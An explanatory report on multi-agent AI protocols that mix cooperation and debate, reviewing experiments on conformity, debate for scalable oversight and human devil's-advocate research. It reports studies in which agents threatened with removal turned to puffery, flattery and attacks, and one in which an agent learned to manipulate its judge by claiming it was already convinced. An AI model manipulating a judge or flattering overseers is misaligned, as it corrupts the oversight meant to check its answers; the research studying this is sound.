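# Hybrid protocols that mix cooperative and adversarial roles among AI agents

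## What is a hybrid protocol?

A hybrid protocol is a set of rules under which several AI agents work on a common task while some of them must oppose or test the answer the group is heading towards. It lies between pure collaboration, in which all agents share their answers and revise towards agreement, and pure debate, in which agents defend opposing answers and each tries to win over a judge. Researchers have tried many mixtures of these older, better-known forms because agents that look for agreement may settle too early and agents that try to win may mislead.

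In this report, an agent is one running copy of a large language model (a program that reads text and writes a continuation) with its own instructions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its output and calls it again. Agents in a same-model group are copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and the messages they have received. In a mixed-model group, the agents run on different models.

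In a round, each agent whose turn it is writes one message. The transcript is all the messages so far, and the harness controls how much of it each agent can read. A judge is an agent or a person who reads the transcript and chooses the final answer. The protocol is the full set of rules. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the agents' roles, who communicates with whom, how answers are revised, when the group submits an answer and where feedback goes.

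A protocol also needs a way to stop, usually a majority vote or a judge. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) points out that a judge decides alone, so its biases directly affect the result.

The word "debate" can mislead newcomers because researchers use it for different designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no accepted definition. Some definitions require the agents to reach a common answer, and some require a judge. The two best-known designs of 2023 are both called "multiagent debate", but one of them doesn't assign any agent an opposing role.

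### Pure collaboration

That one is the design of Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs as follows:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The harness pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's input and asks for an updated answer that uses them as advice.
3. Each agent writes its new answer, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
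4. The answer on which the agents have converged is the result.

Du and colleagues relied on the agents to converge on an answer, which they almost always did. Later versions add a final vote in case they don't. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), for example, agents independently propose solutions to a logic puzzle, argue, adjust their answers and then vote, and a supervisor agent breaks ties.

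The original experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo and two rounds. On 100 arithmetic expressions, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote without exchange got 69%, and the full procedure got 82%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The arithmetic result suggests that reading each other's work improved the agents' accuracy beyond what pooling answers achieved. On the word problems, the four-point gap between voting and exchange is within the margin of error.

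No agent in this design is assigned to disagree, but the wording of the prompts affects how easily agents give way. Du and colleagues found that their agents were fairly agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers.

### Pure debate

The competitive form is older and had a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* so that a person could supervise an AI system on questions too hard for that person to answer or even check. Two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

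The proposal depends on the empirical assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In its example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations alone, but can weigh each one as it comes up.

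An analogy from complexity theory shows what the opponent contributes. Let $H$ be a judge who can make only quick checks. If a single system offers an answer $x$ to a question $q$, the judge can confirm claims of the form "there is an $x$ that passes the check $H(q,x)$". With an opponent who may reply with any $y$, the claim becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some answer survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Real agents don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. They also meant to train their agents for the game by having them play against copies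 of themselves.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, removed the training and the human. They worried that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to repeat it once it has become confident, even when the answer is wrong. So they prompted one agent to take the affirmative side, a second to disagree with it and give its own reasons and answer, and a third to judge. After each round, the judge either ends the debate by declaring that it has produced the solution or lets it continue. If three rounds pass without a solution, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 26% to 37%.

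Even this design isn't purely adversarial. Its standing instruction is that the debaters need not fully agree, because the objective is to find the correct answer. This moderate instruction worked better than one requiring them to disagree on every point.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) formalise the contrast between competitive and consensus-seeking debate by specifying what each agent would maximise. Let A and B hold answers $Y_A$ and $Y_B$, and let $Y_J$ be the judge's verdict. In competitive debate, A maximises $P(Y_J = Y_A)$ and B maximises $P(Y_J = Y_B)$. In consensus-seeking debate, both maximise $P(Y_A = Y_B)$. These objectives are idealised, since a prompted model doesn't literally maximise them. None of them includes the correct answer, so something else has to favour it, such as a judge who can tell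 good arguments from bad.

### Where a hybrid adds its opposition

The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "coopetition" for the middle ground between cooperation and competition. For comparing experiments, it is more helpful to ask where the opposition enters. When agents share a task, a designer can put opposition into their instructions, into the order of stages, or into changes of role over time.

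Two designs work through instructions. A devil's advocate is an agent told to argue against the group's current answer regardless of its own view, while the other agents carry on as before. Motger and colleagues class this as an assigned stance, which they separate from an agent's background knowledge and personality. The other design, a shared goal with protected disagreement, changes every agent's instructions. In Chen and colleagues' version, two agents first answer alone, and if they agree there is no discussion. If they differ, each defends an answer, but both are instructed to seek the truth together. They must supply points the other missed, back claims with quotations and adopt the other side's valid points, although conceding a point would count as losing in pure debate. A judge then decides.

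A critique pipeline uses the order of stages. One agent produces a candidate answer, a critic looks for errors in it, and revision or group approval follows. Yang and colleagues tested two arrangements. In one, a planner breaks up the problem, an executor solves it, and a reviewer either passes the solution or sends it back. In the other, three peers discuss a candidate openly and then all have to approve it before it goes out. A critic differs from a devil's advocate in one respect that matters a great deal: it may report that it found nothing wrong. (Some pipelines never count as debate in the literature, because Motger and colleagues exclude designs in which feedback flows one way only.)

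In rotation and switching, the agents' roles or instructions change over time. The agents may take turns at a role or swap sides, or the whole group may move from competitive to cooperative instructions partway through. In Courtroom-FND, a system in the survey by Motger and colleagues, a prosecution argues that a news item is fake and a defence argues that it is genuine, and the two switch sides across rounds.

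A group can combine these choices freely, for example by rotating the devil's advocate role among its agents. Diversity alone doesn't make a protocol a hybrid. When Du and colleagues told their agents to answer as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on a test of general knowledge rose from 71% to 74%. Agents with different personas or underlying models may well disagree more, but no rule requires any of them to oppose anything.

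### One question under three protocols

A question from the test set of Liang and colleagues shows how the forms differ. Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down again at 3. What is her average speed? The answer is 1.5 metres per second, because she spends longer on the slow leg. If the slope is 3 metres long, she climbs for three seconds and descends for one, covering 6 metres in 4 seconds. The tempting wrong answer is 2, the mean of the two speeds. Suppose agents A and B answer 2 and agent C answers 1.5.

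Under pure collaboration, each agent now reads the other two solutions. A and B may follow C's division of distance by time, see their mistake and switch. Or C may take two matching solutions as evidence against its own and give way. This is conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it and not because of their reasons. If no agent changes its answer, a closing vote returns 2. For 1.5 to win, at least one of A and B has to change its answer, and C usually has to keep its own. Du and colleagues print a transcript in which an agent gave up a correct answer. The problem asked for the true size of a concert audience that someone had overstated by 20% as 48. One agent correctly computed 40, read the other's answer of 38.4, and switched to it.

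Pure debate needs two debaters and a judge. Suppose C defends 1.5, A defends 2, and B judges. C is now not allowed to give way, and one clear calculation may be enough to persuade B. But A is rewarded for arguing persuasively for the wrong answer (the path is equally long both ways, so both speeds count equally), and B started out with the same mistake. The choice of debaters also matters, because if A and B debated, the one told to reject 2 would have no better answer ready. In the transcript that Liang and colleagues print for this question, the negative side opened with a bad objection, that nobody can work out the average without knowing how far Alice walked. The debate still turned to total distance and total time, and the judge settled on 1.5.

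Adding a devil's advocate to the collaborative protocol makes it a hybrid. The agents answer alone, then the harness identifies 2 as the leading answer and instructs B to argue against it before anyone revises. All three agents read B's objection alongside the original solutions, revise and vote. C is no longer the only agent arguing against 2, and B may find the real error in its own method because it has to look for one. However, the harness gives this instruction whether or not the leading answer is correct. If two of the three agents had started with 1.5, the advocate would have had to argue against the correct answer. B may also raise a worthless objection, and A may dismiss C's sound one along with it. A critic in B's place would be free to accept a correct answer, but would also accept 2 if it shared the group's mistake.

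### The single agent as a baseline

Asking a model the same question several times is a way to get several opinions with much less compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled a model repeatedly, with some randomness so that the reasoning varied, and took the most common final answer. With $m$ samples and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, this is the answer $a$ that maximizes $\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. With 40 samples, PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school math word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Each sample is generated without access to the others, which rules out both discussion and conformity.

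Self-consistency works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. When the mistakes agree, it can lower accuracy. Suppose each of three independent samples is right with probability $p$ and all wrong samples give the same answer. The majority is then right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is about 0.65 for $p = 0.6$, which is better than a single sample, but about 0.35 for $p = 0.4$, which is worse, and more samples lower it further. Alice's hill is a question of the latter kind. On the test set it comes from, self-consistency raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy only from 26% to 29.5%. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can count as equal, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays.

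Self-consistency matters here because a group of agents uses far more computation than one agent answering once. Three agents over three rounds write nine answers, and from the second round on they also read one another's. If the group beats a single answer, the reason may be the roles or the extra attempts. A comparison at matched budget gives every method the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or of model calls, so the single agent here would get nine samples and a vote. A user with a fixed amount of money faces the same choice.

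Extra attempts can raise a model's score substantially. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model gpt-oss-120b solved 56.8% of 4,181 competition mathematics problems in one try. It solved 78.8% when it still worked alone but could retry after an automatic checker rejected its answer. Anyone who compared a group of agents with the one-try score would credit teamwork with 22 points that a single agent can gain by retrying.

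A matched comparison must also specify what is matched. Yang and colleagues allowed all their multi-step protocols the same number of retries, yet the planner–executor–reviewer pipeline used about eight times as many tokens per problem as the lone retrying agent. Other researchers equalise total tokens, or only the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. This choice may affect which system does better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalised reasoning tokens and found that the single agent mostly did better, while *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tuned the numbers of agents and rounds for each level of computation and found that the group did better.

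## How do pure collaboration and pure debate fail?

In several controlled experiments, mostly with small models, agents gave up correct answers as they revised towards agreement. The evidence that competing agents put winning ahead of being right is more mixed. Pure debate does badly in some settings and clearly helps in others, depending largely on what the judge can check.

### Ten agents that read one another

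*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested pure collaboration with teams of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). Each agent answered alone and then revised twice. Before each revision, it read the other nine agents' answers, their stated confidence and a shortened version of their reasoning, with a warning that the other agents might be wrong. The team's final answer was the most common one after the second revision.

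Two control conditions isolated the effect of reading other agents' responses. In self-correction, an agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the irrelevant-text condition, it saw reasoning that agents had written about unrelated problems. Both controls kept the ten agents and the final vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, school word problems whose numbers were replaced with large, awkward ones, and from MMLU-Hard, multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

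| Test | Model | Reading peers | Irrelevant text | Self-correction | Tokens per problem: peers / self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
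| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

Reading peers' answers never beat self-correction here, and by Bertalanič and Fortuna's count it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Llama's deficits are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard disappeared when they sampled answers with more randomness (61.7% with peers, 60.0% without). A cautious reading is that the exchange did not help most of these teams and badly hurt one, Ministral on GSM-Hard.

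Most of the extra tokens come from reading. Qwen teams on GSM-Hard wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem with or without peers, but they read 15,812 tokens with peers and 3,060 without. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine cut the total by more than half, but accuracy still didn't exceed that of self-correction. A single Qwen agent with extra room to check its work used 619 tokens and matched the 66.7% accuracy of the ten self-correcting agents on MMLU-Hard.

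### Agreement without accuracy

On MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of Qwen agents finished with the answer that had been most common among their peers one round earlier. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat this as a rate of conformity, but it includes agents who held that answer from the start, and on average 87.2% of a Qwen team already agreed before reading each other's answers. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many agents changed their answers to match their peers.

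The rise in agreement is better evidence. On GSM-Hard, the share of agents in a Qwen team that gave its most common answer rose from 58.4% to 73.0% when the agents revised alone, and to 83.5% when they read one another's responses. For Llama, the final shares were 46.5% alone and 67.6% with reading. Accuracy didn't rise with this extra agreement, so a user who trusted a team because it was nearly unanimous would have been misled.

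Some teams also produced the correct answer and then voted it down. The largest gap was 32.3 points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent finished with the correct answer on 53.0% of problems but the vote selected it on only 20.7%. This measure also needs careful interpretation, because on MMLU-Hard the gap was larger under self-correction for all three models. That is probably because agents working alone give more varied answers, so with four options, at least one agent is more likely to be right, even if only by chance.

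By the last round, Ministral agents that held the correct answer to a GSM-Hard problem abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. In a third of all cases, self-correction succeeded and the exchange failed, while the reverse happened in 5.7%. In 56 of the 100 cases where only self-correction succeeded, a majority of the agents had been right before the exchange began, so a vote at that point would have been correct.

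It is unclear how far this extends to stronger models. In a smaller trial, teams of Qwen2.5-32B reached 96.5% agreement on GSM-Hard but scored 58.6%, against 63.0% for self-correction, so size alone didn't help. Teams of Qwen3-8B did improve in thinking mode, where the model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Their score on MMLU-Hard rose from 86% to 90% when they read one another's output, and to 87% with self-correction. The gap between the two methods is only three questions in a hundred, and Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model in the study.

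### Correct agents that switch

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) looked for the same failure in groups of three agents. They combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten ways, used Du and colleagues' revision prompt, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of exchange. All ten groups became less accurate on commonsense questions, seven on MMLU, and four on grade-school mathematics. Many of the changes were small, but the accuracy of one Llama agent with two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. Accuracy barely changed in groups with two or three GPT-4o-mini agents.

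The difference between tasks may come from how easily an agent can check what it reads. A worked arithmetic solution shows its steps, so a mistaken agent can find its error and a correct one can see why the others are wrong. An argument about which of five everyday phrases fits best gives an agent much less to check.

More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent shared its answer. That looks like conformity, though an agent may also be less confident on questions where no other agent agrees with it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more common.

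These agents read each other's reasoning, so some may simply have been persuaded by a mistaken argument. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) removed the reasoning. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw one line reporting how many peers had chosen a different option, and answered again. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After learning that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

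Hu argues that it is difficult to block harmful switches while keeping helpful ones. A switch is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that recognises harmful switches must also recognise which original answers were right. Models can do this only imperfectly. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the test. Hu also altered the models' internal activations to make them rely more or less on their own answers. In the usable range, this changed how often they switched, but harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together.

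Prompts that tell agents to stand firm make them keep wrong answers as well as right ones, so whether the prompts help depends on how often the agents start out right.

### Groups that start mostly wrong

Hu also let whole groups revise for three rounds. When most agents started with the correct answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final consensus was right 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. When most started wrong, it was right 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Correct minorities lost 71% to 100% of the time, although each run had only 5 to 21 questions to test this on.

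A simple model shows where the tipping point should lie. Let $p$ be the share of agents who are correct, let $\mu$ be the share of the wrong agents who hold the most popular wrong answer, and let $r$ be the wrong agents' average confidence divided by the correct agents'. If everyone adopts the answer with the most confidence behind it, the correct answer wins when $p > (1-p)\mu r$, that is, when

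$$p > \frac{\mu r}{1+\mu r}.$$

Hu measured $\mu \approx 0.61$ and $r \approx 0.95$ from the first answers, which gives a threshold of about 0.37. The real groups tipped near that point. If every wrong agent had made the same mistake with the same confidence as the correct agents, the threshold would have been one half. Groups whose members share misconceptions therefore need more correct agents at the start, which is a particular worry for copies of one model.

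A vote without any discussion would also get most of these questions wrong, but discussion makes the agents unanimous. Users can see from a 6–4 split that the answer is in doubt, and they lose that warning when all ten answers match. This loss of dissent before anyone has settled who is right is sometimes called disagreement collapse, and it is one of the main reasons for appointing a devil's advocate. Hu's agents saw only votes, so a minority with a good argument may do better than these figures suggest.

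### Competition for survival

Competition should at least stop agents from giving way too easily. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied its other effects when the stakes are high. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 in a group where each agent proposed an answer in every round and could see the whole discussion. In the competitive condition, they told the agents that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first. This incentive is more extreme than pure debate normally provides, and the researchers did not assign the agents opposing answers, so the experiment tests the pressure to win more than the debate format itself.

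A separate model scored each message for four kinds of behaviour, which together make up "over-competition":

- puffery, meaning inflated claims about one's own proposal;
- incendiary tone, meaning alarmist or emotional language;
- aggressiveness, meaning attacks that belittle an opponent;
- sycophancy, meaning flattery of the judge or the other agents.

Ma and colleagues used three tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, which has an answer key, agents looked for facts that are hard to find. In Researchy Questions they wrote research proposals, and in Persuasion they wrote short argumentative essays. These two tasks have no answer key, so the researchers checked the agents' factual claims against web searches. In some runs, a "fair judge" agent commented on every proposal after each round and scored it on criteria such as correctness and clarity.

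| Task | Measure | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Researchy Questions | Factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Researchy Questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasion | Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasion | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

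The threat did much more harm where no answer key existed. Over-competition rose by about 0.9 on both open-ended tasks and by 0.12 on the factual one, and factual accuracy fell by roughly half or more. On Persuasion, the share of debates that drifted measurably off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest that an objective answer gives agents something to converge on, which leaves less room for self-promotion. Puffery was the most common of the four behaviours. Flattery stayed rare until the researchers introduced a judge that favoured certain agents whatever they wrote.

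The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task and recovered part of the lost factual accuracy on the open-ended ones. But on BrowseComp-Plus it halved accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10, so better behavior among agents isn't evidence of better answers. Ma and colleagues think the judge's comments made the group converge and discouraged the guesses that a difficult search needs. If so, reducing over-competition brought back the other failure, convergence.

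### Where pure debate works

Pure debate was meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, and there is good evidence that it does. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had the text and defended opposing answers for three rounds. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

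Debate's results depended on having an opponent. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, while the judge asks questions. AI judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the most convincing. This lowered judges' accuracy in consultancy, where nobody could rebut the AI's argument. It raised accuracy in debate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

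Conversations with an AI that argues one side have the same weakness when people are unsure. In experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people with low confidence equally well of truths and falsehoods. Arguing for a falsehood was relatively less successful only with people who were already confident of the truth, who least need a debate.

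Khan and colleagues' result depended on a tool that marked quotations as verified when they matched the story. Without it, they note, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. Many questions offer no such quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included some of these in its nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models of different strength as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It clearly beat letting the judge answer directly only on the tasks where the debaters had an article the judge lacked, and even there the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing. Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it.

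On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than on their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which is close to a same-model group, where the judge has no less knowledge or skill than the debaters.

Later work has mostly narrowed down when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired a proposer with a critic on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, those where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Rebuttals may help more when debate is part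 of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an agent trained without an opponent learned to manipulate the judge, for example by writing that the judge was already convinced. A weakened judge with a critic and a rebuttal came close to the accuracy of a normal judge with only a critic.

Weak judges may still struggle to decide who is right in a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two stronger tiers did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Stronger judges apparently learned something from the conflict itself. Human judges may also be better at this. The finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments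 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that experiments with weak AI judges understate what debate can do for people.

### Two failures to trade off

Kenton and colleagues' data also show that requiring an opponent can make judges less accurate. They separated out the cases in which the strong model had argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When it argued alone, weak judges tended to accept its answer, right or wrong. When a second agent had to defend the other answer, the judges did much better on questions the model had got wrong and somewhat worse on those it had got right. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent, because the model had chosen correctly on 88% of the questions.

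Pure collaboration, by contrast, has no rule that keeps a correct minority answer under consideration. Hu found that agents abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when a panel was unanimously wrong as when it was divided, so even a bare dissenting vote offers some protection. Pure debate guarantees dissent, but it also rewards an agent for defending an answer after the other side has refuted it. Neither form rewards accuracy under Chen and colleagues' formal objectives. A hybrid has to preserve useful disagreement without rewarding persuasion over truth, but the obvious remedy for either problem makes the other worse.

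## What did experiments with human groups find about assigned dissent?

Management researchers and psychologists began comparing assigned opposition with open discussion around 1970. In their experiments, committees with an assigned opponent usually made better decisions than committees that only sought consensus. But a colleague who really disagreed improved people's thinking more than one who had been told to disagree, even when both wrote the same words.

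An assigned dissenter opposes a view because they were told to, while an authentic dissenter disagrees with it. In the example of Alice's hill, agent B, the devil's advocate, is an assigned dissenter and agent C is an authentic one.

The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and genuine dissent, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 the Church introduced a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and in 1983 it abolished the traditional post. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

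### Committees with built-in opposition

Research on committees has focused on two techniques. In devil's advocacy, a member or subgroup attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup presents a plan and its assumptions, another builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two debate before the whole group decides. Cosier argued in 1981 that the fundamental difference is that dialectical inquiry requires a rival plan, and that a group might get the benefit of examining its assumptions without building one.

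Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which members discuss the problem until they agree. The groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. Both techniques led to better decisions than consensus, but members were less satisfied with the process.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. The two techniques therefore seem to make better use of what individuals can contribute, which may explain their advantage over consensus, although beating the average member is a fairly low bar. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus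 Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied rising middle managers and found that both techniques again outperformed consensus.

The result on satisfaction is less certain. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation game instead of the written case. Participants were more satisfied with the two conflict techniques than with consensus, and found dialectical inquiry exhilarating. Groups that used dialectical inquiry also spent more on plant and research, which Chanin and Simko interpreted as better long-term planning. The evidence for better planning is weak, because the study had only 24 groups for four treatments and higher spending isn't necessarily wiser. Chanin and Simko also proposed, but didn't test, a version in which each subgroup argues for the other's recommendations.

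Which technique works better seems to depend on the type of study. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers, with leaders present who could influence the conflict.

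Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the earlier experiments. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that assigned dissent raises the quality of group decisions. But they note that both techniques give a group a structured discussion as well as an opponent, and the structure alone might explain the improvement. A group that has to state its assumptions, hear criticism and respond may do better than one that just talks, whatever its members believe.

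### The same words from a sincere dissenter

Nemeth had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years, and in 1998 she began to test it against real disagreement. She described the first experiment in Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options rose in steps of $75,000 to more than $525,000, and every participant initially favored less than $150,000.

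The experimenters had written all the messages that each participant received. Two supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. They seem to have gained practice in defending their view, although the role is meant to make people question it.

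One possible reason was that nobody knew what the advocate believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this with a management problem that groups of four discussed over eight rounds. An accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition she was simply a dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to oppose what she argued, or known to match it. Afterwards each participant proposed as many solutions as possible.

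Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate, which didn't differ from one another. Even an advocate who openly believed her own case was less useful than the same person making the same case without being asked.

Nemeth and colleagues' findings are consistent with the committee experiments, which compared devil's advocacy with consensus and rated the group's plan. Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere dissent and looked at the ideas individuals came up with afterwards. A devil's advocate can be better than no opponent and worse than a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also pointed out, about this type of evidence, that more creative ideas don't guarantee a better decision.

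Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found the same ranking when they measured how strongly groups favoured information that supported the option they already preferred. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three that either agreed from the start or contained a real minority, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the devil's advocate did. The group's confidence explained part of the effect, which makes sense because people who are sure of their choice see little need to look for evidence against it.

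### How disagreement changes a discussion

The 2006 experiment tested whether authentic dissent improves the decision itself. Its task was a hidden profile, in which each member holds different information and only the combined information reveals the right answer. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. In the full information, candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each member's own file listed three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival, so most people initially preferred the wrong candidate.

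| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant. The result in the third row is more striking, because those groups would have been right a third of the time if they had adopted a random member's preference. Correct minorities did far worse in Hu's groups of language models, which exchanged votes but no facts.

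Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one of the groups that agreed, members stated their preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without exchanging any information. The longer discussions brought up more facts about C, and this accounted for the better decisions. The extra talk probably wasn't enough by itself, because fuller discussion hadn't led to better choices in several earlier experiments. Groups that disagreed also spent less time repeating facts that everyone already knew or that suited the speaker.

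A little disagreement was enough to get these benefits, since groups with a single dissenter did about as well as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates. The experiment had no devil's advocate, so it didn't test whether an assigned dissenter would have prompted the same search.

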